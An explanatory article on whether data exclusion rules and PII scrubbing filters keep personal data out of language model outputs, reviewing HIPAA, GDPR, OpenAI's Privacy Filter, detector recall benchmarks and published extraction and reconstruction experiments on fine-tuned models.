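# Do Data Exclusion Rules Keep Sensitive Identifiers Out of AI Model Behaviour?

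## What exclusion rules forbid and how excluded data can still reach an output

A data exclusion rule forbids an organisation from collecting, training on, retrieving or otherwise processing a listed category of personal data in an AI system. The reasoning is that a system cannot disclose a fact it never received. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the lists tend to name the kinds that do the most harm if misused, such as identity numbers, health details, religion or ethnicity. Exclusion rules can be statutes, company policies, or filters that engineers put in front of a model.

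Nobody can steal or leak a record that was never collected, and an organisation can write down, automate and audit a rule about which data to exclude. But a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can produce a statement about a person in several ways, and only some of them use the data that the rule covers.

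What an exclusion rule keeps out depends on the kinds of data it lists. A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or identity number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier is harmless alone but can single someone out when combined with others. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) gives postcode, date of birth, sex, job title and even handset model as examples. A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person that law or policy protects, such as health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and it may not identify anyone. A rule can therefore remove every name from a text but leave the illnesses in, or the reverse.

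### Four rules in use

The most detailed list is American. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, health insurers and their contractors may do with patient information, and the restriction falls away once the information no longer identifies anyone. Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital gets there by removing 18 categories of identifier. The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the online text of the regulation, lists them:

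- names;
- places smaller than a state;
- all parts of dates except the year;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints;
- full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

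The regulation allows the first three digits of a ZIP code to stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and it puts everyone aged 90 or over into a single age group. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the regulation, also disallows fragments such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Doctors' names may stay, and so may the diagnosis and treatment, because the records are meant to remain useful for research.

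Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove the 18 categories and to have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. If the hospital knows that a record describes the patient as a "former president of the State University", it must remove the job too. HHS reads "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge, so having read studies on how researchers re-identify patients is not enough to count. The department acknowledges that a very small risk of identification remains. HIPAA's other method assesses what someone could do with the data, rather than mainly what the data contains. A statistical expert must certify that a recipient is very unlikely to identify anyone from the data and whatever else is reasonably available.

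Safe Harbor removes names but leaves diagnoses in the data, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives diagnoses special protection. Its Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits the processing of personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It has exceptions, the first of which is the person's explicit consent. A developer therefore needs an exception before training a chatbot on the files of identifiable patients. The GDPR may change. Member governments announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the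 European Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027.

Developers also write their own rules and apply them by scrubbing, which means detecting listed categories of personal data in text and deleting or masking them before use. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small, free model for this job (OpenAI, 2026). It detects eight categories of data and replaces them with placeholders: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Health and religion are not on the list, so a forum post about a user's depression would lose the username but still mention the depression. OpenAI describes the tool as an aid to redaction and warns against treating it as a guarantee of anonymity.

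The fourth form governs documents inside a company. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the firm's own files and email. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can write a rule that stops Copilot from processing any item with a chosen label, such as "Highly Confidential". The rule depends on the label, so it misses sensitive items that lack it. It covers files in two of Microsoft's storage services and emails sent since 1 January 2025, but not calendar invitations. A labelled file can still appear in an answer's citations, even though Copilot has not processed its contents.

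### Where in a system a rule can apply

These examples apply at different points in a system's life. OpenAI's practice illustrates most of them. Four Canadian privacy regulators questioned OpenAI at length, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports the company's answers.

The developer first collects text by crawling public websites and licensing more from publishers and other firms. From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI dropped certain sites that exist to index personal information, but it kept social media. In pre-training, the model works through the collected text in tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts billions of numerical weights to predict the next token better. Before this stage, OpenAI now runs a tool that masks the names and phone numbers of private individuals. Their opinions and characteristics can remain in the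 text, without the identifiers that would link them to anyone.

Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on chosen examples, including some users' conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian regulators report that OpenAI detaches those conversations from user accounts and filters out identifiers before training on them. After fine-tuning, the weights do not change until somebody trains the model again.

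The remaining stages occur when people use the model. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model as context. Copilot does this with company files, and chatbots that search the web do it with web pages. A rule at the retrieval stage determines which documents the search may return. A rule can also apply to the prompt, the text that a user types. One such control, which Microsoft still offers only as a preview, stops Copilot from responding when a prompt contains, say, a passport number. The control does not scan files that the user uploads with the prompt.

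The output is the last stage at which data can be blocked. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about people, and that it keeps a blocklist to stop particular individuals' information from appearing in answers. Most exclusion rules apply at earlier stages, and a rule at one stage does nothing at the others. For example, masking names before pre-training does not affect the documents a search fetches two years later, and a blocklist does not change the model's weights.

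### One patient note and four ways out

Take an invented note from a hospital in Vermont:

> Ilona Varga, born 14 March 1961, record no. 448207. Seen 9 February 2024 in Brattleboro, Vermont. Parkinson's disease, second year. Harpsichord maker, can no longer string an instrument alone. Levodopa raised to three times daily. Varga Ilona to ring Dr Hale about nausea.

The hospital wants to train an assistant on its notes. It applies the Safe Harbor list and, because staff outside the clinics will use the assistant, adds a rule of its own against diagnoses. Its software produces this:

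> (Removed), born 1961, record no. (removed). Seen 2024 in Vermont. (Removed), second year. Harpsichord maker, can no longer string an instrument alone. Levodopa raised to three times daily. Varga Ilona to ring Dr Hale about nausea.

The software detected the name in the heading but missed it in the last line, where the doctor wrote it in the Hungarian order, surname first. Such errors are to be expected, since OpenAI says its own filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions. The name is now in the training text, and the model may memorize it. A model memorizes when it retains specific training examples, beyond general patterns. A medical assistant should learn the general pattern that levodopa can cause nausea. If the model can also complete the line about levodopa with the words "Varga Ilona to ring Dr Hale", it has memorized the note, and a user who types something close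 to the opening may get the rest back.

Suppose the hospital corrects the error and removes every trace of the name. The first pass already removed the diagnosis, but a reader with some medical knowledge can infer it from the mention of levodopa, which doctors prescribe chiefly for Parkinson's disease. A language model has that knowledge from textbooks and health websites, which no privacy rule excludes. If someone asks what is wrong with the harpsichord maker, the model can answer correctly even though no text it processed stated her diagnosis. This is called attribute inference, which means using the remaining data to deduce a sensitive attribute that was never stated. The hospital could also delete the drug, the dose and the remark about stringing instruments, but each deletion leaves the assistant less to learn from.

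The note also still describes a harpsichord maker in Vermont, born in 1961. None of these details is a name, but together they may fit only one person. Anyone could find her by looking through a directory of instrument makers or a few workshop websites, and so could an assistant with web search. Linking a record stripped of direct identifiers back to the person it describes is called re-identification.

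If Vermont has only one harpsichord maker, her trade is arguably a unique characteristic, which the last item on Safe Harbor's list covers. If it has four, her trade identifies her only in combination with her birth year. A hospital that runs thousands of notes through software may never look closely enough to gain the actual knowledge that would oblige it to remove more.

Lastly, excluded data can reach an output through records the assistant looks up when it answers. A year later, the hospital connects the assistant to its live records, which still contain the original note because her doctors need it. A receptionist asks which patients were due to ring about nausea. The system fetches the note, and the assistant replies with Ilona Varga's name and, if the receptionist asks, her disease, even though the model's weights hold nothing about her. A labelling rule like Microsoft's could have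 stopped this if somebody had labelled the note and it was in storage the rule covers. Even then, the citations might reveal her name and illness if both were in the file's title.

### Three claims that sound alike

When a company says its assistant "does not use" health data, people can take it to mean that the company did not process the data, that the model does not contain it, or that the system will not reveal it. Each claim needs its own evidence. Collection records, filter settings and spot checks help show whether anyone processed the data. Researchers investigate whether the model's weights contain it by trying to extract training text. The claim that the system will not reveal the data covers the future behaviour of the whole system, including its search tools and any information users provide. Only output testing or a formal guarantee can support that claim. The best-known guarantee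 is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the probability of an output.

For Varga's note, the claims come apart like this:

| What happens | "We did not process it" | "The model does not contain it" | "The system will not reveal it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses her name and the model memorizes it | False | False | False |
| The model infers her diagnosis | True | True: no text about her stated it | False |
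| Someone re-identifies her by her trade | True of her name | True of her name | False for anyone with a directory |
| The system retrieves the original note | True of training, false of retrieval | True | False |

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, OpenAI said that its models do not contain or store copies of the information they learned from, and that it cannot currently "untrain" a model so that it stops generating a particular person's data. When someone asks for deletion and OpenAI can verify that the data is theirs, it adds the data to the blocklist and filters it out of future training runs. The blocklist limits what the system reveals and the filtering limits what the company processes later, but neither changes the model already in use. OpenAI's two statements about its models are consistent only if "contain" has a narrow sense, in which weights that hold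 no copy of a sentence may still be able to produce it. European law has its own tests for when a model or dataset counts as anonymous.

A rule on inputs addresses the claim about processing. If the organisation enforces it without gaps at every stage of training, the rule also largely supports the claim about the model's contents, since a model cannot memorize a passage it was never trained on. But the system can still reveal excluded data through inference, re-identification or retrieval, even if the training filter works perfectly. The filter can prevent only memorization, and how well it does so depends on how many of the names, dates and record numbers it finds.

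## How much personal data the filters catch

The simplest detectors flag every string that fits a set pattern. For example, a pattern of three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens, will catch most Social Security numbers. Further rules reduce false alarms. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others, so a program can check whether a 16-digit string could be a card number.

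In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote patterns to detect email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and ran them over the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens. Their rules discard placeholders such as 123-456-7890 and phone numbers with impossible area codes, but still let through false matches. For example, 2147483647, the largest value of a common type of computer integer, looks like a Dallas phone number. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that 12.6 million of the 16.4 million apparent email addresses were real, but only about 280,000 of the 1.3 million apparent phone numbers were.

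The filter uses patterns because detectors that rely on machine learning are too slow for a collection of this size. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that a similar filter masks email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Common Pile, a training set of openly licensed text. Such filters leave names in because names have no fixed format.

Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on many sentences in which people have marked the names, places and organisations. The model learns which words and surroundings tend to go with each label, then labels the words in new text. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines this method with pattern rules. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on automated payments, describes the steps. The pattern rules search for items such as email addresses and card numbers, while a language-processing model called spaCy searches for names. Both return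 the position of each suspected item and a confidence score. Presidio ignores items that score below a threshold and replaces the rest with placeholders.

OpenAI built its Privacy Filter by training a model to predict text, as it would for a chatbot, and then retraining it as a token classifier, which labels each token in a text. Given the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the model processes all the tokens in one pass and estimates the probability of 33 labels for each. One label means that the token is not private, and the other 32 mark the beginning, middle or end of an item in one of the eight categories, or an item that is a single token long. A second step then chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, since the middle of an address cannot directly follow a name. The filter replaces "Ben Morgan" with one placeholder and "12 3rd St." with another. Because the model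 uses the words on both sides of an item, it may be able to distinguish a private person's phone number from a company's, which a pattern cannot do.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a file contains 100 phone numbers. A detector flags 120 strings, of which 90 really are phone numbers. Its recall is the share of true instances that it finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its precision is the share of flagged strings that are correct, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one figure:

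F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

Recall is a better figure than F1 for judging an exclusion rule. A miss leaves personal data in the text, while a false alarm removes text that somebody might have needed, and F1 treats the two errors alike. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, but its F1 is low because its precision is poor.

### Privacy Filter's scores

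OpenAI's headline result comes from PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of synthetic text in six European languages. The filter reached 98% recall and 94% precision, for an F1 of 96%. OpenAI then used a reasoning model to review items that the filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled. The model classified about 10,000 of them as omissions from the benchmark. Human reviewers checked 100 of those classifications and agreed with all 100. Correcting for the omissions raised F1 to 97.4%, almost entirely through higher precision.

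The filter scores lower on less familiar material. On SPY, a synthetic collection of medical consultations and legal questions, its F1 was 0.545, with 80% recall and 41% precision. Some of that drop occurs because SPY labels only details about the person asking the question as personal data, so masking a relative's name counts as an error. SPY also contains unusual types of account number, which lowered recall. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples, F1 rose to 0.96. An organisation that can label some of its own documents may therefore do much better than one that uses the filter without fine-tuning.

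OpenAI also wrote synthetic tests to find out what makes the filter fail:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Phone number with a clue just before it ("my home landline number: ...") | 92% |
| Phone number with the clue just after it | 57% |
| Phone number with no clue | 32% |
| Digits written out as words | 67% |
| Items broken up by unusual spacing | 63% |
| Email and web addresses written with "[dot]" | 98% |

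The filter depends heavily on context, which a contact list or a spreadsheet column may not provide. In what OpenAI calls one-hop reasoning tests, recall (the share of personal data the filter catches) fell as the distance between the data and its context grew. For example, a user says early in a conversation that "marigold" will stand for an account number, then gives the number under that name much later. In a test of 13 more languages, recall ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese.

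### Other detectors and real documents

Independent tests give lower figures. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 benchmarks, including 2,000 examples from the collection behind OpenAI's headline result. Recall on those examples was 85%, partly because Uppala counted an item as found only if the filter marked its exact beginning and end, whereas OpenAI's 98% is based on individual tokens. Presidio did worse on the same examples, with an F1 of 0.43 against Privacy Filter's 0.86. On SPY's medical questions, the general-purpose model GPT-4o found 95% of the items and Privacy Filter 82%. Privacy Filter was strongest on email addresses and phone numbers and weakest on people's names and postal addresses, which vary more from place to place.

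Uppala also reports an F1 close to zero for names in Ukrainian and Persian, although OpenAI measured 89% recall in Russian and 86% in Arabic. The tests are hardly comparable, because Uppala used sentences from a general collection for name recognition, while OpenAI generated sentences about private details. On Uppala's collection, the filter's F1 was only 0.40 even in English. Neither test establishes how well the filter would perform on, for example, a Ukrainian hospital's letters.

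Messy writing affects each type of detector differently. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared spaCy, Presidio and the small language model Qwen on 100 tidy examples and 560 untidy ones, such as "my name is john smith i live at 45 oak st boston ma". Presidio's patterns found every Social Security number in both sets. Recall for locations fell from 73% to 46% with spaCy and Presidio, and from 94% to 47% with Qwen, though the locations included invented towns such as "Kellieborough", which may be harder to detect than real ones. Qwen also mistook many card numbers for Social Security numbers. These errors count as misses in the test, but a scrubber that masks both types would still have removed the numbers. More seriously, Qwen returned unreadable output for 2.5% of the untidy examples, so it found nothing in them.

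Most of these benchmarks are synthetic because measuring recall on real text requires somebody to read all of it and mark every item, which exposes the data to more people. Subramani and colleagues measured only precision for that reason. A test builder who inserts invented names and numbers into sentences already knows the answers, but the sentences can be unnatural. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found one benchmark that labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. They relabelled the benchmark to require evidence in the text. With the same output, their own detector then found 92% of Social Security numbers by the new labels and 24% by the old ones.

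Labels also help explain why findings about Privacy Filter appear to conflict. Uppala found that it tends to flag too much. Steele (2026), in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, tested it on more than 500 real documents and found that it flags too little, with recall of 10% on web pages and 38% on health records. Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells a competing product, and the comparison favours that product. One of the sample misses is a tea company's email address for orders, which OpenAI's definition of a private email address arguably excludes on purpose. It is harder to justify the filter flagging nothing when a call-centre agent mentions a Visa card "ending in 4427". The 10% figure probably exaggerates the problem, but it is a reason not to assume that a score from synthetic text will hold for a web crawl.

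The best evidence on real text comes from *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), which examined a public collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers use the collection to train document classifiers. A team of nine had marked sensitive details by hand in 15,956 pages, including 2,342 Social Security numbers and 12,800 dates of birth. On a labelled sample of 1,773 documents, Presidio detected 97% of those containing a Social Security number, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. Social Security numbers have a fixed format and should be among the easiest items to find. Seven of the 11 types of sensitive detail that the team recorded were not covered by any of the four detectors.

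### What 98% recall leaves behind

Suppose a phone number occurs 50 times in a training set and the filter has 98% recall. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the filter catches all 50 copies is 0.98^50, or about 36%. There is therefore about a 64% chance that at least one copy gets through, and the average number that get through is one.

Real misses tend to share a cause. If 50 websites have copied the same page, a filter that misses the number on one will probably miss it on all of them, because the surrounding words are the same. The same can happen if the owner always spells the digits out. At the extreme, 98% recall could mean that, out of 100 people, a filter catches every copy of 98 people's numbers and misses every copy of the other two people's. Any one person would then have only a 2% chance of exposure, much better than 64%, but those two would get no protection.

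Those two may not be a random pair, because the filter is weak on uncommon names and regional conventions. Fifty surviving copies are also worse than one, because a model is more likely to memorize a repeated passage. *The Common Pile v0.1* gives this as one reason for deleting duplicate documents, which reduces the harm from whatever the filter missed.

### Personal data in a public training set

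In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Its makers released it for research in 2023, and people have downloaded it and related datasets more than two million times. The makers ran a face detector over the images, and the download software blurs the detected faces unless the user turns blurring off. In the makers' own test, the detector had a recall of about 91%.

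The auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million items. To check the blurring, they ran a second face detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 of the images. It found a face in 1,445 of them where the original detector had found none. The auditors looked at each one and confirmed 854 human faces; the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaling up gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces in the full collection. Most of those faces are tiny, so they would often be hard to recognise, but the estimate leaves out any face that both detectors missed.

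To find documents, the auditors extracted text from the images, flagged suspicious items with Presidio and keyword searches, and inspected the results by hand. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. A search for words such as "curriculum vitae" produced 3,634 images, of which 805 showed legible résumés that did not look fake. The auditors matched 168 of these to people with a public online presence, usually a LinkedIn profile, by checking that at least three details agreed. They estimate that the whole collection contains at least 136,000 such résumés. Some résumés disclosed a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

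The makers' privacy measures were blurring faces and letting people ask for removal. The blurring filter missed these faces, but neither measure involved searching for documents such as the résumés.

### Personal data that fits no category

Recall counts only the items that someone has labelled. A post on a village forum might read, "The vet who took over the practice by the ferry landing lost her licence over drink, or so people say." It contains no name, number, date or full address, but everyone in the village would know who the vet is, and the rumour may be false. A detector with perfect recall for Privacy Filter's eight categories could leave the post untouched, and this would not count as a miss in any test of those categories.

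No list of categories solves this, because whether a phrase identifies someone depends on what the reader already knows. Opinions are also hard to list, because people praise or insult a neighbour in ordinary words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which used patterns to count email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in training sets, acknowledges that many kinds of personal data do not fit such patterns. Even a listed category can be too loosely defined for a detector to handle. Larson and Leach found that one form might describe a person's health as "good health" while another gave height, weight and eye colour.

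A language model that assesses a whole passage can do better than one that searches for separate items. The French government's compar:IA project publishes conversations between the public and chatbots. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the project leaves out any conversation that a language model judges likely to contain personal or sensitive information, which removes about 5% of the total. This method could catch the story about the vet, if the model recognises that it is about a real person. The project accepts that some cases will get through and provides a form for reporting them.

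### What an imperfect filter is worth

A filter with 98% recall would remove about 12.4 million of the 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile and leave about 250,000. This would greatly reduce exposure but guarantee nothing to any particular person. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) points out that nobody could release scrubbed text if perfect recall were required. It gives about 95% as a practical benchmark for clinical notes and calculates, under its own risk model, that 97.6% would be enough for the search data it examines. Specialised detectors can exceed both figures, at least in laboratory tests. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports 99.7% recall on one set of synthetic notes, but cautions that success on synthetic text from a detector's own field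 is not clinical validation.

Raising a filter's recall can also make it mask harmless text. When Steele adjusted Privacy Filter's settings to flag more, it caught 14 of 15 items in four sample texts but also began to mask words such as "our" and "please". In OpenAI's own demonstration, the filter masks a product's launch date as though it were private. In medical text, where a date or a dose may be essential to a sentence's meaning, such errors would make the data less useful for training.

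For many other purposes, blurring or replacing personal data has little effect on how well models perform. Models trained on CommonPool with and without blurred faces got similar benchmark results. Larson and Leach replaced most of the sensitive details in their scanned pages with invented ones of the same type, and a classifier gave the same answer as before on all 445 résumés they tested. Invented replacements also offer some protection when a detector fails. If a page shows a plausible Social Security number, a reader cannot tell whether it is invented or a real one that the detector missed.

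## Training experiments with identifiers removed

A filter's recall measures how much personal data stays in the text, but not how much of it a model will repeat. To measure that, researchers train several versions of a model on text they have chosen, then try to extract the personal data. They know exactly what each version was trained on, so they can compare a model trained on text containing names with one trained on the same text without them.

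Many experiments on masked text attack a model trained on the original text and mask the names only in the attacker's copy. They measure how much a model leaks when no exclusion rule applies to its training. Testing the rule requires attacking a model trained only on the scrubbed text.

### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach that later experiments followed. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on three collections of text: judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and reviews of healthcare providers. They defined three attacks as games with exact rules. In all three, the attacker can query the model for the probability of any next token but cannot examine its weights.

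In the extraction game, the attacker knows nothing about the training text. The researchers sampled about four million tokens from the model without giving it a prompt and counted how many personal details from the training set appeared.

In the reconstruction game, the attacker holds a training sentence with the personal details masked. It might state that somebody had chemotherapy in May 2022, and the attacker has to name the patient. The attack has four steps:

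1. A public language model fills in any other masked words in the sentence.
2. The fine-tuned model continues the text before the blank many times, and a tagger collects the names it produces as candidates.
3. The attacker puts each candidate into the full sentence and calculates the sentence's perplexity.
4. The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, it is:

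PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 9 means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice between nine equally likely tokens at each step. A model that has memorized a sentence predicts the original version best, so the correct name tends to give the lowest perplexity.

The inference game works the same way, except that the attacker is given a list of candidates that includes the right one. With 100 candidates, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. In each game, the researchers excluded details that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning, such as the names of famous people.

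### How far scrubbing reduced the leaks

The researchers attacked four versions of the model. One had no defence. One trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, at a fairly typical setting. One trained on scrubbed text, and one combined scrubbing with differential privacy. These are the results for GPT-2 Large on the court judgments:

| | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
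|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of personal details recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: correct answers | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference: correct answers from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Perplexity on unseen text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Scrubbing reduced inference to the level of blind guessing. It also raised perplexity from 9 to 16, though much of that rise probably comes from the names, which a scrubbed model cannot predict. When the researchers instead masked personal details in the undefended model's output, its perplexity rose to 14.

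The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because Lukas and colleagues used the same tagger to scrub the training text and to decide which outputs counted as personal details. If the tagger missed an unusual surname, the surname stayed in the training text, and nobody counted it when the model repeated it. The experiment therefore shows that details the tagger removed did not reappear in the outputs, but it could not detect leaks of details the tagger missed. The researchers acknowledge using one tagger for both jobs. They conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage, but they base this on other people's measurements of recall and on the leaks from their unscrubbed models.

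If a scrubber missed 10% of the details and the model leaked those at the undefended rate of 23%, an attacker would recover about 2% of the original total, so scrubbing would prevent nine-tenths of the leakage. This rough calculation assumes that missed details are as easy to extract from mostly clean text as they were before scrubbing, and later experiments give reason to doubt this.

Scrubbing also did little to hide which sentences the model had trained on. The researchers ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell training sentences from new ones. Given one of each, the attack scored the training sentence higher 96% of the time for the undefended model and 82% for the scrubbed model. For the model with both defences, the figure was 50%, no better than chance. Someone who already had a copy of Ilona Varga's note could therefore often tell that the hospital had used it, even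 if the model could not produce her name.

### Attacks on models that trained on the unmasked text

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.*, improved the reconstruction attack. R.R. stands for "Recollect and Rank". The attacker gives the model a masked text and asks it to repeat the text with the blanks filled in, so that the model can use the words on both sides of each blank. After 40 attempts, Presidio picks out the candidate names, dates and places. The attack then ranks each candidate by

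L / (L_base + b)

where L is the fine-tuned model's prediction error with the candidate in place, L_base is the same error for the public model that the developer started from, and b is a constant chosen for each type of model. A low score means that fine-tuning made the candidate much easier to predict, which suggests that it was in the private data.

With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the top-ranked candidate was correct for 26% of the blanks in court judgments, 33% in Enron emails and 29% in a set of synthetic texts. On the same model, the method of Lukas and colleagues was correct for 13%, 19% and 12%. Places were easier to recover than people's names, and the researchers suspect that large cities such as New York are easy to guess.

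*R.R.* concludes that "scrubbed training data is not safe", but all the models in the study trained on the unmasked text. The conclusion is a fair warning to a company that fine-tunes a model on its original files and then publishes a masked copy, because the model can help to undo the masking. It does not apply to a model trained only on the masked copy. Meng and colleagues tested no defences, so they have no figures for the benefits or drawbacks of scrubbing.

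In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) separated guessing from memorization more carefully. They took medical and legal questions that people had posted on Reddit, gave each writer an invented identity, and extended the exchanges into longer conversations with a chatbot. In one, the user asks for help with an email to a doctor, and the chatbot's draft includes a date of birth and a phone number. They attacked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, before and after fine-tuning it on these conversations. They left out people from New York and Los Angeles because the model guessed those cities for nearly everyone.

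| Right answer within 50 guesses, medical data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| City, if the attacker knows only the name | 11% | 16% |
| City, if the attacker has the redacted conversation | 8% | 23% |
| Email address, if the attacker knows only the name | 8% | 16% |
| Email address, if the attacker has the redacted conversation | 9% | 21% |

The model could guess some email addresses before fine-tuning because people often build them from their names, so only the increase after fine-tuning is evidence of memorization. That increase is modest, since an attacker with 50 guesses still fails about four times in five. The model got dates of birth right in fewer than 3% of cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, also leaked email addresses. After the researchers fine-tuned it through its public interface, the success rate for an attacker who knew only the name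 rose from 5% to 13%. Larger models leaked more. Within five guesses, fine-tuning improved success with email addresses by 14 percentage points on a model with 14 billion weights, but not at all on one with 3 billion.

Furukawa and Oprea then scrubbed the conversations with Presidio and fine-tuned again. Presidio found every email address and almost every name and phone number, but only 62% of locations. It sometimes missed street addresses and ZIP codes, or labelled them as people. It found every date, but only 13% of the items it masked as dates were dates. Many of the others were ZIP codes or quantities of medicine.

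The researchers do not report an attack on the scrubbed models, so their results do not establish how many of the missed locations the models would have revealed. They did measure the damage to the models' usefulness. Perplexity barely changed, rising from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data. But when a task required the model to use personal details that the user had supplied, the scrubbed medical model answered without placeholders only 64% of the time and the scrubbed legal model 85%, compared with 100% for the unscrubbed models. A model trained on text full of placeholders may, for example, sign a patient's email with a placeholder instead of the patient's name. Replacing real details with invented ones would probably avoid this problem, because the training text would then contain ordinary names.

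### Secrets that the filter does not look for

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) is a comparison that includes an attack on a model trained on scrubbed text. The researchers generated 5,000 synthetic patient records and added 100 more, each with a made-up name and a made-up drug, such as "Mabsartinib", at the end of the medication list. They planted the 100 records in groups of 20, with between one and 64 copies of each. Because the drugs do not exist, a model can learn a drug's name only from the record that contains it.

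The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, fine-tuned two open models on the records in various ways. To test for leaks, they gave each model planted records cut off just before the drug's name, then ranked the true drug against 6,300 other invented names by the probability the model assigned to each. The table gives the share of planted drugs that ranked first.

| Training method | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
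|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Original records | 86% | 73% |
| Records scrubbed with OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 87% | 68% |
| Original records, with about a quarter of tokens left out of the training objective | 53% | 37% |
| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Records rewritten by GPT-5.5 with rare details replaced | 5% | 1% |
| Original records, with differential privacy | 0% | 0% |

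Removing identifiers made little difference for records that appeared in 64 copies. Qwen completed these records with the right drug 99% of the time after training on the original data and 94% after training on the scrubbed data. For records that appeared in only one copy, the figure fell from 16% to 7%.

Drug names are not among the categories that Privacy Filter detects, so this does not count as a failure of the filter. The test also assumes an attacker who already has nearly all of the patient's record. It measures how well a model memorizes the rest of a record once the identifiers are removed, and the model did so about as well as before. The equivalent in Varga's note would be the line about the harpsichord. The filter did make one error in a record that the paper prints. It masked the patient's name, address and Social Security number but left "DOB 1996-08-18", although dates are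 among the categories it detects.

Rewriting worked much better. In the privacy-aware version, a language model was instructed to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one. The instruction did not list categories to look for, so the model could replace an unfamiliar drug with a common one. According to Zhao and colleagues, models trained on these rewrites predicted unseen records nearly as well as models trained on the originals, while differential privacy made predictions substantially worse.

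However, a model can predict records well and still be medically wrong. In the printed example, GPT-5.5 changed the patient's age from 29 to 42 and her heart bypass to a different procedure. A smaller rewriter, Qwen3.5-4B, added a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, which the original record does not mention. A model trained on many such records might learn false associations that these tests would not detect.

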